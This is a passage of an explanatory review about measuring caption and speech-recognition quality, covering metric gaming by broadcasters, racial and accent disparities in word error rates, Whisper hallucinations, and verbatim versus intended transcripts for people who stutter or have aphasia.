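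Adding a limit on delay helps, but a broadcaster can meet an average limit while some programmes have much longer delays. A British broadcaster with ten hours of news at three seconds' delay and five hours of sport at 7.5 seconds would average exactly 4.5 seconds, and so follow Ofcom's recommendation, while its sports viewers waited much longer. A limit for each type of programme would prevent this. In Canada, the easiest way to raise a score is to submit a programme that is easy to caption, which selecting programmes at random would prevent.

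### Value capture: forgetting what the number is for

Under Goodhart's law, a broadcaster may still know that viewers want something other than a high score, but in value capture it no longer recognizes the difference. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, quoted by Thompson and colleagues, argues that metrics "reduce diversity and variety" in what people value and make it harder for them to notice that they had a choice.

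A captions manager might start out wanting deaf viewers to enjoy comedy as much as everyone else does. But her employer asks each month whether the captions scored 98, so she hires, trains and plans to reach that score. When viewers complain that captions give away the punchline, she checks the score, sees 98.6 and concludes that the captions are fine. She hasn't cheated, and the score may be correct, but she no longer asks whether deaf viewers can enjoy the jokes.

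The Canadian scoring guidelines require evaluators to treat every topic alike because "we cannot know the viewer's priorities". A believable error about a celebrity's age therefore lowers the score as much as one about an evacuation route. This makes scores more consistent, since evaluators don't have to guess what each viewer cares about. But a broadcaster that cares only about its score has no reason to take extra care with the evacuation route.

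Value capture is a plausible risk in captioning, but it has not been documented so far. Thompson and colleagues found wide differences between viewers, which a single score would hide, but they did not study how broadcasters behave after a regulator adopts a metric. Having no metric is also a problem, because it leaves broadcasters free to decide which viewers' priorities matter. The researchers suggest using metrics to track progress towards complete captions, with full wording and detailed sound information, and letting viewers' devices adapt the result.

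Delay is a better candidate for a numerical limit than accuracy. Anyone with a recording can measure how many seconds late the captions are, without weighing one error against another, and the same limit can apply to people and software. Thompson and colleagues consider delay a much easier target for regulation than accuracy, though they do not yet know how much delay is unacceptable. The broadcast captions they recorded were 8.5 seconds late on average, which would exceed the Canadian limit, but the United States has no numerical limit.

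## Which speakers are misrecognized most often?

A speech recognizer's average error rate can improve while the system gets worse for some of its users. Suppose 90% of the words in a test come from one group, with a word error rate (WER) of 5%, and 10% come from another group, with a WER of 25%. The average WER is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 25%, or 7%. If a new version lowers the first group's WER to 3% but raises the second group's to 40%, the average falls to 6.7%, and a developer who looks only at the average will see an improvement.

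Disaggregated evaluations, which report results separately for each group, have repeatedly found higher error rates for Black speakers than for white speakers in the United States. According to Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, researchers also agree that recognizers do worse with children, and most find the same for non-native speakers. Findings about women and older adults conflict, and Herron and colleagues attribute much of this to differences in method.

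### Black and white speakers in the United States

Koenecke and colleagues tested the speech recognizers that Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft offered before 2020. They used interview snippets from 73 Black and 42 white speakers, matching the two sets by snippet length and the speakers' age and gender. The average WER was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. It was 41% for Black men, 30% for Black women, 21% for white men and 17% for white women. Transcripts were close to useless, with a WER above 50%, for 23% of Black speakers' snippets but only 1.6% of white speakers' snippets.

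Those systems have since changed, so the figures are out of date, but the researchers' test of the cause is still relevant. A recognizer may fail because it is built for different words and grammar, or because it misidentifies the sounds. To separate these causes, the researchers found 206 matched utterances in which a Black and a white speaker of the same gender and similar age had said identical words, such as "and my mother was a". Across the five systems, the average WER on these phrases was 19% for Black speakers and 10% for white speakers, about the same ratio as before. Since the words matched, the difference had to come from pronunciation, rhythm, pitch or the recording itself.

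*Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance* (Li, Cohen and Pakhomov, 2024) examined the recordings. The Black speakers' interviews came from the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL), which combines recordings from several places and periods. Interviewers in Princeville, a small, almost entirely Black community in North Carolina, had used cassette tape. OpenAI's Whisper had a WER of 56% on the Princeville tapes, but 29% on 316 utterances by Princeville residents in a documentary made with professional equipment. Li and colleagues call this problem "confounding by provenance". Dialect and recording quality both vary by location, so comparing locations can't separate their effects.

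This is a good objection to the Princeville figures, although the film's editors may also have picked people who spoke clearly. It explains less of the overall 2020 result. Koenecke and colleagues' interviews in Washington, DC were digital, yet the median error rate there was 31%, compared with 18% and 15% at the two California sites where the white speakers lived. The identical phrases can't be used to test this objection because they came from the same recordings.

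The Black speakers in Rochester, New York, had a median error rate of 20%, close to that of the white speakers. A linguist counted features of African American English in 150 snippets and found the fewest in Rochester, more in Washington and the most in Princeville. Error rates rose in the same order. This suggests that the systems had trouble with African American English, which some Black Americans use much more than others.

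A remaining weakness was that the white speakers all came from California and the Black speakers from the East. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* avoided this by using only speakers from Washington State. Sixteen people said the same list of words, with each word in the phrase "write ___ today", under similar recording conditions. Four commercial systems, tested in 2022, had an average WER of 15% for white speakers, 20% for African Americans, 21% for members of the Yakama, a Native American people, and 23% for Mexican Americans. The gap therefore doesn't depend on region, wording or equipment. Its size is uncertain because, with four people per group, one unusual voice can change a group's average a lot.

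### What scripted speech can and cannot show

More than 2,300 people recorded themselves on their phones in quiet rooms for *FairLENS* (2024), a dataset for testing speech recognition in law enforcement. They read scripts, including the Miranda warning that American police give to suspects, though some scripts left details for the speaker to fill in. When two groups read the same text and the software has a higher error rate for one, differences in vocabulary or grammar can't be the reason.

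But a script also hides any problems that a speaker's usual vocabulary and grammar cause. Someone who would normally say "She happy" reads "She is happy" instead. Herron and colleagues therefore recommend shared texts for isolating the effect of a person's voice, but warn against using them to estimate the gap that people encounter in practice.

Synthetic speech gives even tighter control. In *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity*, Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026) used software to speak 120 sentences in 24 voices that differed in gender, age and accent. They studied how speech models represent these clips internally, not how well the models transcribe them. As a quality check, they had a recognizer transcribe every clip and regenerated any clip with more than 5% of its words transcribed wrongly. That makes sense for their purpose, but it removes clips that would matter most in a study of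 misrecognition.

For Meta's Fair-Speech dataset, Veliche, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition*, paid 593 people in the United States to record voice commands. The prompts were broad, such as how the speaker would search for a song, and people chose their own words so that the recordings would sound natural. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, later described the speakers as all reading the same sentences, and concluded that differences in WER between groups must come from the sound or the recognizer. That doesn't follow, because the groups may have worded their commands differently.

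Conversation is much harder to transcribe than commands. *Decoding disparities* tested four systems on nurses' conversations with Black and white patients at home. The best system had an average word error rate (WER) of 59% and a median of 39%. Patients often answer a nurse's questions in fewer than five words, and for utterances that short the system's WER was 86%, mainly because it assigned words to the wrong speaker even when it had recognized them correctly.

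### Pronunciation and grammar

Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the recognizers' problem was with sound. They also tested language models, which predict the next word, and found that on average the models predicted Black speakers' words slightly better than white speakers', probably because the Black speakers used fewer different words. But the language model GPT-2 had a perplexity (roughly, the number of plausible next words) of 305 for "he a pastor", compared with 67 for "he's a pastor". So grammar could cause errors that the average doesn't reveal.

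In *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, Mojarad and Tang (2026) measured the effects of grammar and pronunciation separately. They ran five open systems on 10,036 CORAAL utterances from 223 speakers. They studied one grammatical feature, the omission of "is" or "are" (as in "She happy"), and one pronunciation feature, the loss of a word's final consonant (as in "tes'" for "test"). Omitting the verb had the larger effect on the word error rate (WER) of the whole utterance. Dropping the consonant mainly caused errors in the word itself, and significantly raised the utterance's WER in only one system. When both features occurred together, their effects added up without amplifying each other.

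If a speaker of African American English says "They almost alike" and the recognizer writes "They are almost alike", the word error rate (WER) against a verbatim transcript is 33%, or one insertion over three words. An evaluator who accepts the added verb is judging the output by standard English rather than by what the speaker said. Under that standard, a system that rewrites the speaker's grammar can still get a good score.

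The pronunciation result is less certain than the grammar result. Mojarad and Tang used software to decide whether a speaker had dropped a consonant, and it agreed with one human annotator on 64% of words and with another on 41%. The annotators agreed with each other on 60%. Mislabelling makes words with and without a dropped consonant look more alike, so the true effect may be larger. The speech recognition systems they tested were also small or fairly old, and included the smallest English version of Whisper. Still, larger or better-trained versions of the same system made fewer errors overall but were not consistently less sensitive to either feature.

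Training on the right speech can narrow the gap. In *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023), researchers used dialect-identification software to select recordings for extra training. This cut the recognizer's WER on African American English by 7.7% and the gap with mainstream American English by 38.9%, both in relative terms. But the gains may not carry over to recordings from other sources. When Li and colleagues trained Whisper further on CORAAL, its average WER on other CORAAL recordings fell from 34% to 27%, but its WER on the Princeville documentary rose from 29% to 82%.

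### Have the gaps narrowed over time?

Many developers hope that larger systems trained on more data will close these gaps without special effort. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 16 prominent systems released between 2021 and 2025, using eight datasets of accented English. Each dataset was used to compare a standard accent, either mainstream American or southern British, with the accent that had the highest average WER. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points for Irish English to 26 points for Vietnamese-accented English.

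The gap narrowed significantly in only two of the eight datasets. In one of these, which covers accents of Britain and Ireland, the gap grew again with each of the latest releases. With the newest system, it was back to 9.2 points, the average for the whole period.

Comparing a standard accent with the one a system recognizes worst shows how badly the system can fail, but it exaggerates the gap for a typical speaker with a nonstandard accent. The worst of 22 accents will usually look worse than the worst of six, even if the system is equally good with both sets. The dataset with 22 accents also has only about five second-language speakers per language background, so one person who is hard to understand could put an accent in last place. In another dataset, the American baseline is a single recording of one of the researchers.

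With only 16 systems in the study, a modest narrowing of the gaps could easily miss statistical significance. Four of the eight datasets also come from the same collection of speakers. The study is good evidence that gaps don't reliably shrink as systems improve, but weaker evidence that they have stayed the same. None of the test sets contains African American English.

Metzger and colleagues also measured how much worse later systems could be than earlier ones. In all eight datasets, the average setback was larger for the worst-served accent than for the standard one, though not significantly so in two. The biggest setback, 65 points, was for speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, between OpenAI's Whisper Large v2 in 2022 and Meta's MMS in 2023. These are rival systems with different aims, and people who kept using Whisper were unaffected. But a company that switched to MMS because it was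 newer could have made its product almost unusable for Nkore speakers. The pattern isn't limited to MMS. NVIDIA's Canary, released in 2025, transcribed one Nkore speaker's "draw me a sheep" as "turn me a say", while Whisper transcribed it correctly.

### Benchmarks as language policy

Metzger and colleagues argue that speech recognition has a language policy, even though no authority wrote it. A language policy determines which varieties of a language count as standard in schools, courts or broadcasting. Developers tend to test their systems on the same few benchmarks, and by choosing those benchmarks they decide whose speech a good system has to understand.

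To support this, the researchers counted the English datasets on which developers had reported results for the 16 systems. Only 12 of 61 evaluations used a dataset with explicit attention to accents. Four of the ten model families had no such evaluation. Mainstream American English was always included, often in several settings, such as phone calls, lectures and audiobooks.

Benchmarks matter partly because they help developers notice setbacks. Meta built MMS to cover more languages, and its developers reported that it trailed Whisper on some standard tests. But they had no comparable test for Nkore-accented English, so they had no way to notice a fall of 65 points.

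An overall average can hide high error rates on accented speech even when the benchmark includes it. Meta tested MMS on the whole of Common Voice, a collection of volunteer recordings in many languages. Accented English is a small part of the English recordings, which are only part of the collection, so even a large increase in errors on it would barely change the score. OpenAI reported Whisper's results on the English recordings separately, which gives accented English more weight.

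The count of 12 is slightly strict. It would be 13 with CORAAL, which OpenAI also used to test Whisper. A bigger weakness is that the researchers did not test whether developers who evaluate on accents build fairer systems. Canary did worse than Whisper with Nkore speakers, even though three of Canary's nine evaluations included varied accents, so testing on some accents may do little for others. The argument explains why setbacks go unnoticed more convincingly than why they happen.

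### Absolute and relative gaps

Ginjala and colleagues tested nine open models on Fair-Speech and on part of Common Voice. On Fair-Speech, Black speakers had the highest word error rate of seven ethnic groups with every model. The difference from white speakers was statistically clear for every model except Whisper large-v3, which had error rates of 10.2% for Black speakers and 9.4% for white speakers. Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR 1.7B had a larger gap but recognized both groups more accurately, with error rates of 8.5% for Black speakers and 2.8% for white speakers.

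Researchers can express a gap as a difference in percentage points or as a ratio. The table compares Black speakers with the group each model recognized most accurately, which was not always white speakers.

| Model | Black speakers' WER | Best-served group's WER | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2-large | 41.6% | 26.3% | 15.3 | 1.58 |
| Granite-Speech 8B | 12.1% | 5.3% | 6.8 | 2.28 |
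| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 8.5% | 2.8% | 5.7 | 3.03 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 10.2% | 3.3% | 6.9 | 3.13 |

Wav2Vec2 has the best ratio but the largest gap in points. It appears to treat speakers equally only because it makes many errors with everyone. Ginjala and colleagues call Granite the fairest of the competitive models because of its ratio, but Qwen would make fewer errors with Black speakers and has a smaller gap in points. Qwen's ratio is high because it makes so few errors with white speakers.

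If a new version halves every group's error rate, the gap between groups in percentage points also halves, but the ratio of their error rates stays the same. The gap is therefore more useful for estimating how much extra correcting a group has to do, and the ratio for checking whether all groups have shared equally in the progress. Neither shows whether the system is good enough for any group, so Ginjala and colleagues sensibly recommend publishing each group's own error rate as well as a relative measure.

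Many studies instead compare each group with the overall average. In the example at the start of this section, the smaller group's WER rose from 257% above the average with the old version to 497% above it with the new one. This comparison shows the setback that the average hides. Like any ratio, though, it can improve when a system gets worse. When Ginjala and colleagues blanked out 30% of the sound in each Fair-Speech recording, the ratio between the error rates of the worst- and best-served ethnic groups fell for all nine models, because every group's error rate had become high.

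### Hallucinations on Indian-accented speech

A hallucination is text that matches nothing in the audio. Ginjala and colleagues looked for hallucinations by counting inserted words in 511 Common Voice recordings of Indian-accented English. They compared three sizes of Whisper:

| Whisper model | WER | Substituted words | Inserted words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 17.6% | 12.9% | 3.2% |
| Medium | 13.2% | 10.0% | 1.5% |
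| Large-v3 | 19.0% | 8.3% | 9.6% |

On Indian-accented recordings, the largest model mistook the fewest words for other words but had the highest word error rate (WER), because it inserted so many words that nobody had said. Its insertion rate was only 1.0% for American accents and 0.5% for Canadian accents. Five newer models that pass the audio to a large language model all had insertion rates below 3.1% on the Indian-accented recordings.

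Of the 495 words that large-v3 inserted, 43% came from repetition, 48% filled out the grammar of a sentence, and 9% added new content. In one case the output repeated "the 1st day of" over and over. A few long repetitions like this could account for a good share of the total, so a typical Indian-accented speaker may do better than the 19% average suggests, while a few get useless transcripts. Invented content is rarer but harder for a reader to catch. The model turned "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys" into "perhaps we should just go and see what happens", which a deaf reader would have no reason to question.

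Silence also triggered hallucinations, and its effect varied by accent. Inserting a pause equal to a quarter of each recording's length more than quadrupled the small Whisper model's WER for African accents but barely changed it for Canadian accents. With much longer pauses, the large model's WER fell from 19.2% to 14.5% for Indian accents but rose from 7.7% to 30.4% for speakers from England. Tests on clean, continuous speech therefore can't reliably identify which accents will have high error rates in a call full of pauses.

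### How to compare groups

The way WER is averaged can change which group has the highest error rate, even on the same recordings. If one member of a two-person group recorded 90 utterances with a WER of 10% and the other recorded ten with a WER of 50%, the average over utterances is 14%, but the average over speakers is 30%. Herron and colleagues recommend averaging for each speaker first, so that people who recorded more utterances don't dominate their group's result.

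Veliche and colleagues show that the choice of statistical method can change which group appears to be misrecognized most often. One of Meta's models had raw average error rates of 5.1% for Hispanic speakers, 4.9% for Black speakers and 4.0% for white speakers. When they used a statistical model that allowed for differences between individual speakers, the estimated error rate for Black speakers was nearly twice that of either other group. The order of two income groups also reversed. A few people with very high error rates probably distorted the raw averages.

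Details of the test set-up can matter just as much. For the small Whisper model on the Fair-Speech dataset, Veliche and colleagues reported word error rates of 4.5% for white speakers and 17.0% for Black speakers, whereas Ginjala and colleagues reported 10.5% and 18.6%. The rate for Black speakers was therefore 3.8 times the rate for white speakers in the first study but 1.8 times in the second, mainly because the two studies' figures for white speakers differed.

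Groups also overlap. In Fair-Speech, men had a much higher WER than women, but the men were also far more likely to be Black. The dataset also seems to show that native English speakers are harder to recognize than non-native speakers, which Ginjala and colleagues attribute to the large share of Black and Native American people among the native speakers. Comparing people who differ in only one respect avoids such mistakes. It can also reveal combined effects. In the 2020 interviews, the difference between men and women was 11 points among Black speakers and four among white speakers.

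The difficulty is that each extra division leaves fewer people in each group. Herron and colleagues give a formula for the number of speakers, n, that each group needs:

n = 2(z₁ + z₂)²σ² / δ²

Here δ is the gap researchers want to detect, σ is the standard deviation of error rates between speakers, and z₁ and z₂ depend on how certain they want to be. With typical requirements and a standard deviation of 15 points, detecting a 10-point gap takes about 35 speakers per group, and detecting a 5-point gap takes about 140. Recording more speech from the same people helps only a little, because the main uncertainty is whether those people are typical. Fair-Speech has 180 Black speakers but only 17 Middle Eastern or North African ones.

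Herron and colleagues suggest that when a group is small, it can make sense to leave out speakers with extreme results, since their difficulties may have nothing to do with the group. This is reasonable for a linguist isolating the effect of an accent, but it is a poor way to decide whether a product is ready, because it may exclude the people for whom the product doesn't work.

### Deaf speakers and people with dysarthria

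These studies sort speakers mainly by race, accent, gender, age, income or first language. They don't report separate results for deaf speakers or for people with dysarthria, speech that is slurred or hard to understand because the muscles are weak or poorly controlled. Meeting software may have a far higher error rate for a deaf employee than for her colleagues, but the published averages wouldn't show it.

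Parkinson's disease is a common cause of dysarthria, and Herron and colleagues cite research showing that it makes speech harder for software to recognize. If one in 20 men in a test has Parkinson's but only one in 100 women does, they explain, researchers who overlook the disease may wrongly conclude that the recognizer is biased against men. They advise controlling for the disease where possible. But someone who has Parkinson's needs to know the error rate for people with the disease, and a developer can measure it only by recruiting enough of them and reporting their results separately. The same is true for people who stutter, although evaluators must first decide what a correct transcript of their speech would be.

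## What is the correct transcript of speech with a stutter?

The correct transcript of stuttered speech depends on what someone will use it for. About 1% of people stutter. They may repeat a sound or word, stretch a sound out (a prolongation), or be unable to get the next sound out (a block). A verbatim transcript keeps everything the speaker said, including repetitions and fillers such as "um". An intended transcript gives what the speaker meant to say and leaves out these disfluencies.

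Suppose a man who stutters phones a clinic and says, "I I need to to cancel my my appointment." One speech recognizer removes the repeated words but gets a word wrong, while another transcribes exactly what he said.

| Output | WER against verbatim transcript (9 words) | WER against intended transcript (6 words) |
|---|---|---|
| "I need to cancel my apartment" | 4/9, or 44% | 1/6, or 17% |
| "I I need to to cancel my my appointment" | 0% | 3/6, or 50% |

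The first output scores much better than the second against the intended transcript, even though it is missing the word the clinic most needs. But the second matches the verbatim transcript exactly. An evaluator could defend using either transcript as the reference, and which recognizer scores higher depends on that choice.

### Eleven recognizers, two references

Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki (2026), in *What Counts as an Error?*, measured how much this choice matters in practice. They ran 11 open models on 3,430 samples from FluencyBank Timestamped, a set of English interviews with people who stutter that comes with both kinds of transcript. Before scoring, they removed capitals and punctuation but kept repeated words and fillers. The same six models came out best on both references, in a different order:

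| Model | Intended WER | Rank | Verbatim WER | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Canary-1B-v2 | 13.85% | 1 | 21.95% | 2 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 16.13% | 2 | 25.01% | 3 |
| NVIDIA Transducer | 23.84% | 3 | 28.30% | 6 |
| NVIDIA Fast Conformer | 25.60% | 4 | 25.49% | 4 |
| NVIDIA CTC | 27.43% | 5 | 17.20% | 1 |
| NVIDIA QuartzNet | 30.75% | 6 | 28.10% | 5 |

Toyin and colleagues call the rankings unstable, which is true mainly of the better models. Across all 11 models, the verbatim and intended rankings correlate at 0.86, because the weak models do badly on both references. Among the six in the table, which are the ones a developer would choose from, the correlation is only 0.20. A dictation company that picked its model by verbatim WER would choose NVIDIA CTC, whose error rate on intended text is about twice Canary's. A speech clinic that picked by intended WER would make a smaller mistake,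 because it would choose Canary, which is second best on verbatim text.

The choice of reference transcript also matters for people who don't stutter. Cheng and colleagues tested dictation software on people reading scripts aloud, who sometimes repeated or corrected themselves. Turning on Gemini's clean-up setting, Smart, lowered its WER against the script from 6.9% to 3.9%. The default setting did better against what the readers actually said, with a WER of 3.7% compared with about 4.7% for Smart.

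In *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable*, Wagner, Zusag and Thallinger (2026) compared verbatim and intended transcripts of the same TED talks and meetings, two of the sources in the public leaderboard. Whisper's WER on the talks varied from 5.7% to 7.3% depending only on which transcript was the reference. That 1.6-point difference is more than twice the spread among the leaderboard's ten best English systems. For the meetings, they estimate that about 60% of Whisper's reported errors were differences of style rather than missed content.

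### Why some recognizers smooth out a stutter

Part of the explanation is how a model turns sound into text. Canary and Whisper are autoregressive, which means that they choose each piece of text using both the recording and the text they have already produced. If x is the recording and y₁, y₂ and so on are the pieces of text, the probability of a transcript is:

P(y | x) = ∏ P(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, x)

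When the caller repeats "to", the model has already written "I need to". Another "to" is an unlikely next word in most written English, so the model may skip the repetition and write "cancel", even though the repetition is in the audio.

CTC (connectionist temporal classification) models have no such memory of the text. They give each short slice of the recording a label πₜ, either a piece of text or a blank, and treat the labels as independent of one another once the recording is known:

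P(π | x) = ∏ P(πₜ | x)

Software then merges identical neighbouring labels and deletes the blanks. A second "to" after a short gap stays in the transcript because the formula doesn't make it less likely after the first. A prolonged "s" produces a run of identical labels, which merge into one. Prolongations were the easiest kind of stutter for the best model on each reference, while repeated parts of syllables and repeated groups of syllables were the hardest.

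The best evidence for this explanation comes from two NVIDIA models with the same kind of encoder and the same training data. NVIDIA Transducer, which uses earlier text, did 3.6 points better than NVIDIA CTC on intended transcripts and 11.1 points worse on verbatim ones. The pattern is weaker elsewhere. Fast Conformer and another CTC model, Wav2Vec2, had nearly the same WER on both references. One autoregressive model did better on verbatim text, though it got most words wrong either way. (Verbatim references are also longer, which in itself lowers the WER.)

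Training data also affects whether a model transcribes a stutter. In *J-j-j-just Stutter*, Sridhar and Wu (2025), who both stutter, ran two versions of Whisper on podcast clips. Version 2 transcribed one clip as "So, j-j-j-j-j-just", while version 3 transcribed it as "so just". Both versions are autoregressive, so that design can't explain the difference.

Wagner and colleagues point out that OpenAI trained Whisper on a huge collection of transcripts in mixed styles, without indicating which style the model should follow. They trained copies of a smaller Whisper model on data with different shares of verbatim transcripts. When that share was between 15% and 85%, the model transcribed some disfluencies and omitted others, with no setting to control which. A recognizer can therefore leave out part of someone's stutter even though nobody decided that it should.

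Both kinds of model can fail when a stutter is more severe. One speaker in the interviews said, "i had the th the th th therapy". The CTC model transcribed this as "i had the ta the ta they they a rapi", which is no use to a therapist who wants to study the repetitions. Canary's output was "I had the tape, the tape, the repeat", a WER of 200% against the intended "i had therapy". Canary's version is arguably worse for a reader because it consists of real words and doesn't look like a failed transcription.

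### Neither transcript is a plain record

Even a verbatim transcript depends on someone's judgment about what counts as a word, a stutter or a pause. Sridhar and Wu's verbatim reference for the podcast clip was "so just", without the repeated "j". Version 2 of Whisper kept that repetition, which the researchers regard as a strength, but it counts as an error against their reference. The verbatim transcripts in FluencyBank Timestamped, by contrast, include partial words such as "th". Because the two studies use different standards for "verbatim", their verbatim error rates aren't directly comparable.

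Listeners also disagree about what they hear. Tang, Li and Wu (2026), in *Disability-First AI Dataset Annotation*, review the labels in Sep-28k, the largest public English dataset of stuttered speech and the source of the podcast clips. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, its annotators scored 0.62 on repeated words, 0.40 on repeated sounds, 0.25 on blocks and 0.11 on prolongations. They were trained but were not clinicians, and probably did not stutter. Sridhar and Wu reviewed 2,621 of the clips and changed the labels on about a quarter. A long "ummmm", for example, can be a prolongation or a sign that the speaker is thinking. Sridhar and Wu listened for changes in tempo and breathing, and for strain in the voice.

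Tang and colleagues wrote new annotation guidelines with people who stutter and speech-language pathologists, the clinicians who treat stuttering. Even with their expertise, these participants often heard the same speech differently. In the guidelines, Tang and colleagues ask annotators to pay attention to breathing and pauses, and warn developers against the common practice of cutting silence out of training recordings. A block may be completely silent, so a transcript of only the words omits it, even if every word is correct.

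Intended transcripts require someone to judge what the speaker meant. Wagner and colleagues had GPT-4o make theirs from verbatim transcripts by removing fillers and fragments and reducing repetitions and false starts to their final form. The speakers did not check the results. Transcribers can also be inconsistent about what to remove. Toyin and colleagues print an intended transcript from FluencyBank Timestamped that begins "for uh as long as", with the filler still in it.

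Word error rate (WER) alone is a poor way to score an intended transcript, because the transcript is supposed to convey a message. Meaning-based scores can also be misleading. When Whisper transcribed the intended sentence "you're a bully" as "your your bullet", BERTScore still gave it 0.84 out of 1. SeMaScore gave it 0.37, but heavily penalized "20 percent" when compared with "twenty percent". Toyin and colleagues recommend reporting WER together with a meaning-based score for uses such as dictation, and verbatim WER for clinical work.

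### What people who stutter want

Toyin, Apampa and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs*, surveyed 40 people who stutter and 30 speech-language pathologists. The people who stutter generally rated intended transcripts, which leave out the stuttering, more useful because they wanted help with communicating and presenting themselves. The pathologists preferred verbatim transcripts, which show the words a client struggled with, for assessing clients, documenting their speech and planning therapy.

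However, the preferences do not depend only on which group a person belongs to. When the survey asked about tools that detect stuttering in a recording, about 65% of respondents who stutter and expressed a clear view preferred a tool that shows when and where they stutter to one that only detects whether they do. One wanted an app that "shows the moments or words where I stumble the most". The same person may want a clean transcript for colleagues and a detailed record for private use.

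The researchers report which kind of transcript respondents tended to prefer, but not how many preferred it. They recruited through clinicians' professional networks and local communities, so people in therapy may be overrepresented, and most respondents described their stutter as mild to moderate. About 42% of the respondents who stutter did not use voice-based AI tools. A common complaint was that voice assistants stop listening during a block or a long pause. When they do, the rest of the sentence is missing from any transcript, whatever its style.

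The same researchers reviewed 228 papers on stuttered-speech technology from 2010 to October 2025. About 59% of the speech recognition papers aimed at intended transcripts, usually without saying so. The reviewers often had to infer the aim from the dataset or the application, and for about 7% they could not. The field's aims therefore mostly match what the surveyed speakers wanted, but a pathologist looking for a verbatim system would struggle to tell which papers are relevant. Fewer than 20% of all the papers reported working with people who stutter or clinicians, mostly to collect data.

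Other researchers put more weight on the harm of removing a stutter from a transcript. Tang and colleagues call this usual practice "default erasure". Sridhar and Wu argue that verbatim transcripts give people who stutter agency over how a transcript represents their speech. In *A Cross-Community Agenda for Speech AI*, Teleki, Wenzel and colleagues (2026) cite research on video meetings by Jingjin Li, Shaomei Wu and Gilly Leshed, which found that fluent transcripts can erase a speaker's identity as a person who stutters. They also report that the stuttering community wants more control over whether and how transcripts keep disfluencies.

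For that last claim, Teleki and colleagues cite Sridhar and Wu along with *Our Collective Voices*, a study of a Chinese dataset that researchers built with a grassroots stuttering community. Sridhar and Wu, who both stutter, make an informed argument but did not survey anyone, so they can't show how common their view is. Wu also contributed to most of the work on this side of the debate, including the paper by Teleki and colleagues, so these sources are not fully independent of one another.

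The survey results are compatible with the case for verbatim text, because respondents judged which kind of transcript would be useful, while advocates of verbatim text are mainly concerned with who decides. Someone could prefer a clean transcript of a job interview and still object to software that removes the stutter without asking. *STEAMROLLER* (2026) describes a system that removes disfluencies from transcripts. People who stutter agreed that it worked and largely kept their meaning, and they suggested using it for interviews and meetings. But the test compared the cleaned text with ordinary recognizer output that included errors, so it doesn't show that they would prefer cleaned text to an accurate verbatim transcript.

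### What people with aphasia want

Aphasia is a language disorder caused by brain damage, such as from a stroke. It can make words hard to find, and speakers may repeat themselves or abandon a sentence. In *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) showed people with aphasia five versions of a sentence spoken by someone else with the disorder. The speaker tried several times to say "he", broke off after "wanted to", added an "um" and a stray "ball", and ended with "they were having a ball".

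The first version kept everything. The others successively removed fillers, word fragments, repeated words and repeated phrases. All six people who answered chose the cleanest version, "He wanted to, they were having a ball", and strongly agreed that it best reflected what they had meant to say. They also wanted users to be able to choose. Some who were earlier in recovery or still in therapy were interested in less cleaned transcripts so they could follow their progress.

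Six people from one university support group can't represent everyone with aphasia. The options didn't include a transcript of only what the speaker intended to say. The cleanest version still contains the abandoned start "He wanted to", though the speaker may have meant only "They were having a ball". Deleting repetitions usually recovers the message when someone stutters, but it can't supply a word that a person with aphasia was unable to find. An accurate transcript of what that person intended may require asking them.

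Mei and colleagues then used the version their participants had chosen as the standard for testing six commercial services on interviews with 321 people with aphasia. They also tested other levels of cleaning. Whisper did significantly better than Amazon's service with little cleaning but significantly worse with extensive cleaning, although average error rates differed by no more than two percentage points across the levels. The outputs date from October 2023, so the ranking is out of date, but an evaluator could use the same procedure for any group of speakers.

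Teleki and colleagues contrast people with aphasia, who preferred the cleanest text, with people who stutter, whose identity a fluent transcript can erase. The groups may really differ, since many people who stutter have done so since childhood, while aphasia usually begins later in life. But the survey of 40 people who stutter found that they also preferred clean text, and participants in both groups saw uses for a record of their disfluencies. The transcript's purpose seems to matter at least as much as the speaker's condition.

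### Recognizers with a choice of style

If the right transcript depends on its use, a recognizer should be able to produce both verbatim and intended transcripts. Wagner and colleagues extended Whisper to do this. They had both kinds of transcript for each training recording, picked one at random, and placed a matching marker at the start of the model's output. Because the recording was the same for both transcripts, the model had to rely on the marker to determine whether to include a repetition. After training, a user can select a style by setting the marker.

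They compared the result with other systems on English recordings, scoring each system against both references:

| System | Verbatim WER | Intended WER |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper medium | 10.9% | 14.2% |
| CrisperWhisper | 6.4% | 20.5% |
| AssemblyAI Universal-3-Pro | 4.9% | 21.1% |
| Reverb | 5.2% | 11.5% |
| Wagner and colleagues' model | 4.0% | 9.4% |

CrisperWhisper, a version of Whisper for verbatim transcription, keeps disfluencies, so it does well on the first reference and badly on the second. Reverb, which works only in English, lets users set how verbatim the text should be on a continuous scale. The new model does best on both references, so offering a choice does not have to make either kind of transcript less accurate.

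Much of this ability was already present in Whisper. When the researchers trained only the new markers, the model's F1 score for detecting disfluencies in English rose from 12% to 53%. (F1 combines the share of real disfluencies the model finds with the share of its detections that are correct.) Training more of the model raised the score to 91%. The model can also use the recording to add disfluencies back to a clean transcript, so a client could keep the clean version and give a therapist the verbatim one.

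The verbatim setting is less certain to work well for people who stutter. Wagner and colleagues tested style control on recordings with planned disfluencies. They also used interviews with people who stutter, but only to test word timing. Their F1 score for cut-off words in English was just 43%.

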